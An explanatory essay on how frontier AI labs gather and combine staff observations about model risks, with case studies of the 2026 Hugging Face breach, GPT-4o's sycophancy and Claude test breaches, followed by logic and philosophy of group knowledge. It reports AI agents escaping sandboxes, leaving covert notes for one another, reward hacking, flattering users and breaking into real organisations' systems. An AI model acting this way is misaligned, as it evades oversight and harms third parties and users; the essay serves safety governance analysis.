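# How AI labs combine what individual staff observe about model capabilities and risks

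## What staff at an AI lab observe and who decides on it

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Each employee sees part of what the models can do and how they misbehave. One reads records of a model at work, another runs a test, and another keeps the servers running. A much smaller group decides whether to continue training a model, let staff use it or release it, and relies on the other employees for most of what it knows about the model. Whether this group gets to see the employees' observations together is partly a question about AI safety and partly an old question about organisations.

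The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

An observation here is something a staff member has noticed about a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, whether or not anyone has written it down. A lab can have many observations but no organisation-level picture, which is an account of capabilities and risks that combines observations from several people and is available to decision-makers.

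### From training to release

Most frontier models are large language models. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes aligning the model to human preferences, red-teaming it (attacking it to find its weaknesses) and adding safeguards to the product, such as monitoring.

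Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the grader checks only the result, a model can score well in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI gives an example from its own training, in which a model had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The model found a way to write files into the place where the original was stored, obtained it and copied it. This earned a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

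An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work on a task over many steps. During training and testing, agents normally run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Each run produces a transcript of the agent's actions, their results and often its chain of thought, the working notes that the model writes before it acts. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of these runs, far more than its staff could have read as they happened.

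An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluation under way at the time of the breach, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most the model could do.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company get it. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During internal deployment, employees can let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI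 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post.

Two kinds of document accompany this process. A system card is the report that a lab publishes when it launches a model, with the results of its safety tests. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a lab sets out which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it will test for them and what safeguards it will then require. Anthropic published the first of these, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance. One feature they tend to share, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, is a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

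Safety frameworks rate models against capability thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A rating of that kind brings stricter safeguards, so whether a model gets them depends a good deal on what the people who set the rating have heard. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should also have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

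### Who sees what

In an October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three former OpenAI safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This is plausible for risks that show in a transcript or a test result. People with no safety role are the first to see other risks, and what each person sees depends heavily on their job.

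A researcher who reads transcripts sees how a model got its result, which a score for completing the task doesn't show. In one OpenAI training run, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the interface had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with root privileges (full control of the machine), and used them to change the time stamp and complete the task.

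An evaluator knows how hard a test pushed the model. If a model fails most of a set of hacking tasks, but the evaluator gave it little time and left out a tool that a real attacker would have, the failure is very weak evidence that the model can't hack. Labs know about this problem in general. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to treating a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound. But nobody can work out how weak a particular test was from a rule like that without asking the person who ran it. A model may also fail because a task is impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible.

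An infrastructure engineer sees machines and network traffic, and can recognise at once that traffic is odd without knowing what it implies about the model. On 27 June 2026, for example, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep (a systematic probing of network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in an evaluation.

A product tester who works with a new model all day may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. For example, a tester might find the model's accounts of its own work a little too smooth but be unable to point to a false statement in any of them. A reporting form has no obvious place for that impression, but labs do care about how models describe their work. When OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that one of its shortcomings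 was how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The lab decides what outside contractors can see. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six there for four months. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined.

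Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read employees' conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Her comment appears in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report. OpenAI responds in the same article that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. An assessor who learned something important over lunch could need the company's help to put it in a report.

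Very few people see some models, even inside the lab. For example, only a small number of OpenAI staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If one of them had noticed something strange in it, few colleagues could have confirmed or corrected that impression.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the decision-making body closest to the staff is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of safety leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG assesses what a frontier model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees the leadership's decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments,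 OpenAI (2025) said the SSC has the authority to delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. Under this arrangement, even if a staff observation convinces the whole SAG, it changes nothing unless the leadership agrees or the SSC intervenes.

The November 2026 post keeps these roles but describes them loosely. The company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so it is hard to tell which determinations go to either body. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, but OpenAI maintains that the team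 remains.

The SSC's members work less closely with the models than anyone described so far, though some know the field well. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to keep AI systems under human control, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Directors also have a legal duty that affects how they respond to bad news. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on the condition that directors of the new corporation consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026).

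An earlier edition of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer, one person responsible for carrying out the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes Risk Reports central and provides for outside experts to review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects members of Anthropic's board, has had a formal role in this process. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and approves the company's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief the Trust regularly.

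Under the February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, councils such as the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

It is doubtful how firm these arrangements are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance, which includes who decides and who checks, was 20%. The researchers often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented something like an executive risk officer in detail; G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not. The scores rate documents,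 and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scoring also involves judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. But if the internal rules are as vague as the published ones, employees will have the same difficulty as outside readers in working out where a concern should end up.

### From observation to decision

Between the person who sees something and the body that can act on it lie five steps:

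1. Noticing: someone sees something and takes it for a sign of an ability, a misbehaviour or a weak safeguard.
2. Recording: that person puts it in a form that lasts, such as a ticket, a saved transcript or a caveat in a test report.
3. Passing on: the observation goes to somebody else, preferably somebody responsible for acting on it.
4. Combining: someone sets it beside other people's observations and works out what they amount to together.
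5. Reaching a decider: the result comes before a person or body with the power to stop a run, restrict a model or hold back a release.

Real cases do not always follow this order. A worried employee may call an executive and write nothing down. Recording can also come before noticing, since computers save transcripts whether or not anyone reads them. Much of what OpenAI learned about its models' behavior after the breach had been in its records for weeks or months.

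Combining observations is the easiest step to overlook, because each observation may have its own innocent explanation. A weak test may reflect a limited budget, odd traffic may come from a misconfigured job, and a tester may have been tired. Someone who saw all three together might suspect that the model was more capable than its score indicated and was acting outside its task. Nobody will see them together unless the lab arranges for it or gets lucky.

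Staff observations sometimes reach decision-makers and affect what they decide. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns its own researchers had voiced. Public accounts contain almost nothing about how those concerns led to the delay, so it is hard to judge whether it resulted from the lab's procedures or from the persistence of a few people.

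Decision-makers may also hear everything and go ahead anyway, because they disagree about the risk or lack the courage to stop. Better information would not change that. If they did not know, the remedy depends on which of the five steps the information stopped at. For example, simplifying the reporting form does not help if nobody noticed anything to report, and neither does a complete database if nobody compares the reports in it.

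## Cases from 2025 and 2026: what staff saw and what the company concluded

Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to show roughly where the information stopped. Before the Hugging Face breach, several groups at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem, but nobody combined what they had noticed. In two other cases at OpenAI, people with the power to act heard a concern and decided that something else mattered more, so combining it with other observations would have helped only if the result had carried more weight with them. At Anthropic, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody noticed anything for about three months.

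### The Hugging Face breach

Nearly everything known about who saw what comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Many of the events took place in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran inside its research environment so that agents could install tools without using the internet. Agents in separate runs, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, began leaving each other notes there, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

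| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message on the board. | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store, partly with information from the board. | "Around the same time", an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. |
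| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the store. | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents made the store unavailable. | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the store offline and rebuilt it. The board's existence and significance were "not apparent to leaders" in charge of detection and response. |
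| 7 July | – | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board. | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed. |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. |
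| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. | An alert led responders to ExploitGym again. They saw no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | – | Responders found Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected, compared notes with Hugging Face and connected the two incidents. |

Anyone who had seen only the July findings could reasonably take them for an ordinary break-in through a flaw in third-party software. OpenAI responded accordingly. It rebuilt the store, removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the functions they had abused and told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about the flaw. Combined with the sightings from May and June, however, the findings show that agents had been getting past boundaries through the same store for about six weeks, and had been helping one another do it. That would have been a good reason to doubt that fixing one flaw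 was enough. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store came online.

The late-May sighting may have mattered most, because it concerned the model's training, which rebuilding the store could not fix. The research model that did most of the damage was trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and the route to the internet. A model that had sometimes earned rewards with the help of a message board might well look for one again. On 8 July, agents running this model found a new way to leave notes in the rebuilt store. OpenAI reports the overlap but does not claim that the training caused the behaviour. Still, somebody who knew about the board in May could at least have asked what the model was learning from it.

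That question comes more naturally to an alignment researcher (someone who works on getting models to do what their developers intend) than to a security engineer, who has a vulnerability to fix. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way a division of labour can hide information without anyone intending it. OpenAI does not name the team that saw the behaviour in May or say whether that team told anyone, though the company has since started writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate.

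Poor communication can't be the whole explanation, however. If OpenAI's wording is accurate, the responders of 27 June knew about the board, and on-call staff still advised that the run could go on. They may have had sensible reasons, since some traffic that looks like hacking is normal in a hacking test. They were also deciding only whether to stop one run, and may not have heard about the earlier sighting. But if people who knew of the board found it tolerable in June, leaders might have done the same in July. Even so, the combined picture would probably have delayed the restart of 7 July. Whether that would have prevented the breach depends on what OpenAI would have done with the delay, since the agents went on to exploit flaws that nobody knew about.

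OpenAI made the final connection with help from Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own breach. It also said that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had come up in its investigation, which showed that each company had been looking at part of the same incident.

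OpenAI may also have had a clue in May, when its agents in training runs used publicly exposed login tokens to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach, and it doesn't say whether any employee knew of the May activity at the time. An employee who did know would have had reason, on 16 July, to wonder about the company's own agents.

#### Hindsight and the limits of the evidence

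OpenAI admits only that it could have responded sooner. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than that. According to the article's summary, OpenAI watched models escape in late May and let the evaluation run, which makes two events look like one reckless decision. In OpenAI's account, a team saw the escape in May, and the advice to let an evaluation continue came on 27 June, possibly from people who had never heard of the escape.

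The table above has a similar bias, because it includes only the alerts that turned out to matter. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts its responders handled in those weeks, or how many of those turned out to be unimportant. If there were hundreds, the June alert may have looked much like the rest. The May sighting is harder to excuse this way, because a team had seen agents on the internet, which a sandbox exists largely to prevent.

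All of this rests on the company's own timeline, which the outside investigation can't confirm. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. They were not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training, which employees knew about the earlier board, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They could measure the scale of the activity in July, when about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 of them joined the attack.

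Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. This is a serious gap because outsiders can't judge whether the on-call staff were careless in June or made a fair decision given the information they had.

Some of the people who could explain who knew what in May have left OpenAI. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Their public statements mainly concern the dismissals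 and the company's work with outsiders, not what staff knew in May.

### Warnings that reached executives

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reported for the New York Times on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach. The two thought that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no further security measures followed.

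The executives replied to the emails and gave a reason, although the headline suggests they ignored them. The emails had reached them, so a better reporting channel would have made no difference. The same article also describes a message that did get stuck. Patrick Wardle, of a nonprofit that studies security and privacy risks, says his team submitted a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme for reporting them. The submission stalled there until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer directly.

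The emails are less well documented than the breach. The reporters saw messages but mostly paraphrase them, and the employees spoke anonymously. The article does not date the emails exactly or name the executives who replied. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the reporters that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises "a need to move faster". In the article he neither confirms nor disputes the exchange.

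OpenAI's technical report supports the employees on the main point. Before the breach, the company monitored chains of thought mainly when staff were using models to write code, and much less during research runs. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. If the two employees were asking for something similar, agreeing might well have changed the outcome. OpenAI's estimate should be discounted somewhat for hindsight, because the company made it after learning what the attack looked like. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often the new monitors raise false alarms, and people who get too many of those stop responding to them.

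The executives already had the warning, so hearing it from more people might have made little difference. But they may have lacked an example. A general worry about monitoring is easy to discount when a release date is at stake, because the drawbacks of a delay are certain and the harm is hypothetical. The May sighting would have made the harm much less hypothetical. It isn't public whether the emails came before or after that sighting, or whether the executives ever heard about it. Part of what looks like a decision to accept a risk may therefore have been another failure to combine what staff had seen.

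In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that staff had complained about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later shared it with some board members.

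These employees mostly feared spies, so their complaints should not be read as predictions of what happened in July 2026, but one complaint bears on it directly. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. People who feared foreign governments and people who feared unmonitored models therefore both had reason to ask for a review of the sandboxes. A leader might have refused each group separately but agreed to the review if they had asked together.

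OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the sources said that in August the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, is more pessimistic about what warnings can achieve. He wrote that competition is so intense that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, better information would change only the decisions where the safer choice causes little delay.

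Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, says he too had been warning for months, in his case that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He believes this is why he lost his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak's account at least suggests that the two people who wrote the emails weren't the only ones worried about monitoring.

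The balance can shift. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the New York Times article appeared, and by then it had a very public example of what can go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has explained one earlier decision in much more detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

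OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched the update. The update had done well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

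The company had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good numbers because a few expert testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users. A week later it called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on something its other measurements missed.

The case for launching was also weaker than it looked. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count, along with other measures. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on these tests, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI acknowledges that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, and separately that the A/B tests lacked the right signals, but it doesn't connect the two. The testers were the only people in the process whose judgement didn't depend on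 what users liked, which was a reason to give them more weight than their numbers alone would justify.

Doing more to combine what staff knew might well have helped here, more clearly than in the case of the emails to executives. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Other employees were researching related problems, such as mirroring (a model reflecting a user's views and mood back at them) and emotional reliance, but this work had not become part of the pre-launch checks, none of which tracked sycophancy. A tester who felt that something was off and a colleague who knew what sycophancy looks like could together have turned that impression into a question OpenAI could test. Decision-makers would have found a bad result on a sycophancy test much harder to overrule than an impression.

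The testers may deserve less credit than they seem to in hindsight. GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had doubts about those updates, or about versions that turned out fine. If someone feels uneasy before every launch, the unease in April was weak evidence of a problem. Even so, OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so delaying it for another week of testing would have done little harm.

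OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and hallucination (making things up), as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy tests to the process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its release. These are sensible remedies for concerns that decision-makers hear but undervalue, but they all apply before a launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal evaluation, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so no launch review would have caught the problem.

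### Anthropic's late-found incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It found suspicious transcripts that day and halted its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the incidents involved six test runs and three models, and that the earliest dated from April.

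In the tests, Claude had to find a piece of secret data on a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misconfiguration involving Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests for Anthropic. In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

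Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in all. The evidence had been in its transcripts from the start, but nobody looked for it until an embarrassing incident at another company prompted them to. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did catch a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded. Its security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Nothing in the press accounts indicates that anyone traced the package to Anthropic before the company's own review.

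If no employee had noticed anything, there were no staff observations to combine. Anthropic's remedies fit that reading. It promised closer monitoring of transcripts, better investigative tools and stricter checks on infrastructure that its partners run. According to one document given to the model, it had no internet access, but a machine's settings gave it access. Someone at Anthropic and someone at Irregular could have found this mismatch through a routine check, by going through the setup together before the first test. That wouldn't have required anyone to notice something odd.

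Hindsight matters less here than in the other cases. The July reviewers knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for, and in April few people would have searched a hundred thousand transcripts for a model attacking a real company. But an engineer can check in minutes whether a test machine can reach the internet, and Anthropic's instructions to the model depended on the answer.

It is uncertain whether any employee noticed something wrong before July. *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "neither we nor our evaluation partner were aware of this misconfiguration" until the additional monitoring that month. No public account mentions an employee who knew earlier. But the statement covers only the two companies' awareness of the misconfiguration. It would still be true if an engineer at one of them had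 opened a strange transcript in May, assumed that the real company in it was part of the exercise, as Claude did in some runs, and moved on.

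## When an organisation counts as knowing something

In an article on the Hugging Face breach, Constantin wrote that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI wrote more narrowly that an internal team had observed it. Both statements rest on the same observation, but they mean the same thing only if a company knows whatever one of its teams knows. Anthropic's statement that it was unaware of the misconfiguration in its tests is similarly unclear, because "we" could mean everyone at the company, its leaders, or the people who later investigated.

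Logicians, philosophers and judges have all tried to say when a group knows something. Their answers differ partly because they serve different purposes, such as working out what a group could learn if its members shared what they know, or deciding whether to punish the group.

### What two employees know together

A widely used set of definitions comes from two computer scientists. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, were writing about networks of computers, but their definitions apply equally well to people. They start with a single person, whose information rules out some possible worlds (ways things might be) and leaves others open. The person knows a statement p if p is true in every world left open. The actual world is always one of these, so nobody can know something false. For a group, they define several levels:

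- Someone knows p if at least one member knows it.
- Everyone knows p if each member knows it.
- p is common knowledge if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end.
- p is distributed knowledge if p is true in every world that all the members' information, taken together, leaves open. A world drops out as soon as any one member can rule it out.

Common knowledge implies that everyone knows, which implies that someone knows, which implies distributed knowledge. The implications do not generally run the other way. (The organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas uses "distributed" differently, for knowledge that nobody could survey as a whole.)

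Suppose that Ana, who reads transcripts at a lab, knows that agents leave notes on a certain server. Ben, a network engineer, knows that this server can reach the internet. Neither knows what the other knows. There are four possibilities:

| Agents leave notes on the server | The server can reach the internet | Ana's information | Ben's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
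| Yes | No | Leaves it open | Rules it out |
| No | Yes | Rules it out | Leaves it open |
| No | No | Rules it out | Rules it out |

Only the top row remains possible in both columns. Ana and Ben therefore have distributed knowledge that agents are writing to a machine connected to the outside world, although neither of them knows this individually. Ana may assume that the notes stay inside the sandbox, and Ben may assume that only ordinary software uses the connection. If they shared what they know, they would have a good reason to check what else the agents can make the server do.

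If Ana emails Ben about the notes, he knows both facts, so the group has moved from distributed knowledge to one member knowing both facts. Halpern and Moses call this fact discovery, and a lab achieves it when it combines observations successfully. If Ben writes back and Ana reads his reply, everyone knows. They still lack common knowledge, because Ben can't be sure that Ana has read the reply. She could confirm that she has, but then she couldn't be sure that he had read the confirmation.

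Halpern and Moses prove that no number of confirmations is enough to create common knowledge if messages can get lost. They illustrate this with two generals who will win only if they attack at the same time, and can communicate only by a messenger the enemy might capture. Neither general can ever safely attack. Even when messages are sure to arrive, uncertainty about when they arrive can prevent common knowledge in the strict sense. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised definition of common knowledge for settings where the traditional kind does not arise.

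A lab can usually manage without common knowledge. To stop a dangerous run, only one person with the authority to stop it needs to know about the danger. Common knowledge matters more when people will act only if they expect others to join them. For example, five team leads may each know that a test was too weak, but be willing to object to a launch only if the others do. Telling each lead privately that the test was too weak won't help, but saying so in a meeting might, because each lead then learns that the others know.

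The definition of distributed knowledge counts people as knowing everything that follows from their information, however long it would take them to work it out. It also depends heavily on who belongs to the group. A transcript that no employee has read adds nothing to what the employees know together. But Halpern and Moses built their framework for computers, so one could count the lab's servers as members too. The lab would then have distributed knowledge of everything its stored transcripts imply, including those nobody has read. In that sense, Anthropic had distributed knowledge of its three incidents from the day they happened, though this knowledge was of little use to anyone.

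#### Why talking is not always enough

Under the standard definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of something that its members couldn't learn by talking to one another. Logicians call the requirement that members always be able to learn it this way the principle of full communication. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) credits the principle to Wiebe van der Hoek and colleagues, and describes it as a desirable feature of any notion of group knowledge.

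One problem is that people may lack the words to share what they know. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) describes two people, each of whom can rule out a world that the other considers possible. No sentence in their language is true in one world and false in the other, so neither person can tell the other which world to discard. Under the standard definition of distributed knowledge, they have still ruled out both worlds between them. Some logicians prefer a stricter definition that counts only what follows from sentences the members know, and under that definition the two people have not ruled out both worlds.

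The GPT-4o testers were in a loosely similar position. They sensed that something was off but had no word for it that decision-makers could use. In such a case, it may help to show a colleague the model directly. Galimullin and Kuijer similarly note that the standard definition allows people to share information without sentences, for instance by pointing.

The other problem concerns statements about ignorance, such as "agents have reached the internet, and the head of security doesn't know it". An engineer may know that agents have reached the internet, and the head of security may be aware of not knowing whether they have. Between them they have distributed knowledge of the whole statement. But the head of security can never know it, because the statement stops being true as soon as the engineer passes on the news. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) uses a statement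 of this form to show that distributed knowledge is what people's information implied before they talked, which can differ from what they would know afterwards.

No lab should mind making such a statement false, since that is the purpose of reporting. But the distinction matters when investigators later add up what employees knew, because they are describing the company as it was before anyone compared notes. Their total doesn't show that anyone had the combined picture at the time. Ågotnes and Wáng also prove that once the members of a group have shared all their information, whatever is distributed knowledge among them is common knowledge too, but a company with thousands of employees will never come close to sharing everything.

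### Four accounts of group knowledge

The logical definitions do not settle which of these levels, if any, counts as the organisation's knowledge. Philosophers disagree about this, particularly about whether a group can know something that none of its members knows.

According to the summative account, a group's knowledge consists only of what its members know. In a simple version, a group knows something if enough of its members know it. This fits a lot of everyday speech. Someone who says that the night shift knows the alarm is broken usually means that the people on the shift know it. The account also avoids suggesting that a group has a mind of its own.

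It is hard to say how many members must know something before the organisation counts as knowing it. Almost everything worth knowing about a frontier model is known to only a small fraction of a lab's staff, so under a majority rule the lab would count as ignorant of nearly all its own work. Even unanimity may not be enough. Suppose all seven members of a safety committee have privately worked out that a test was too easy. Each assumes that nobody else has noticed and doesn't want to hold up the launch, so they never discuss it, and the committee approves the model based on the test. It seems odd to say that the committee knew about the problem when it deliberated and voted as if the test were sound. But if the model later did harm, many people would want to say that the committee knew.

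The USS Palau, a US Navy ship that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied, is an example from the other direction. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) describes how each member of the navigation team contributes one piece of information, and the crew steers successfully although no member knows the ship's location. If the crew as a whole knows where the ship is, the summative account is wrong. A defender of that account could reply that the crew doesn't know and merely has a procedure that works, and Hiller and Randall accept that this reply is possible.

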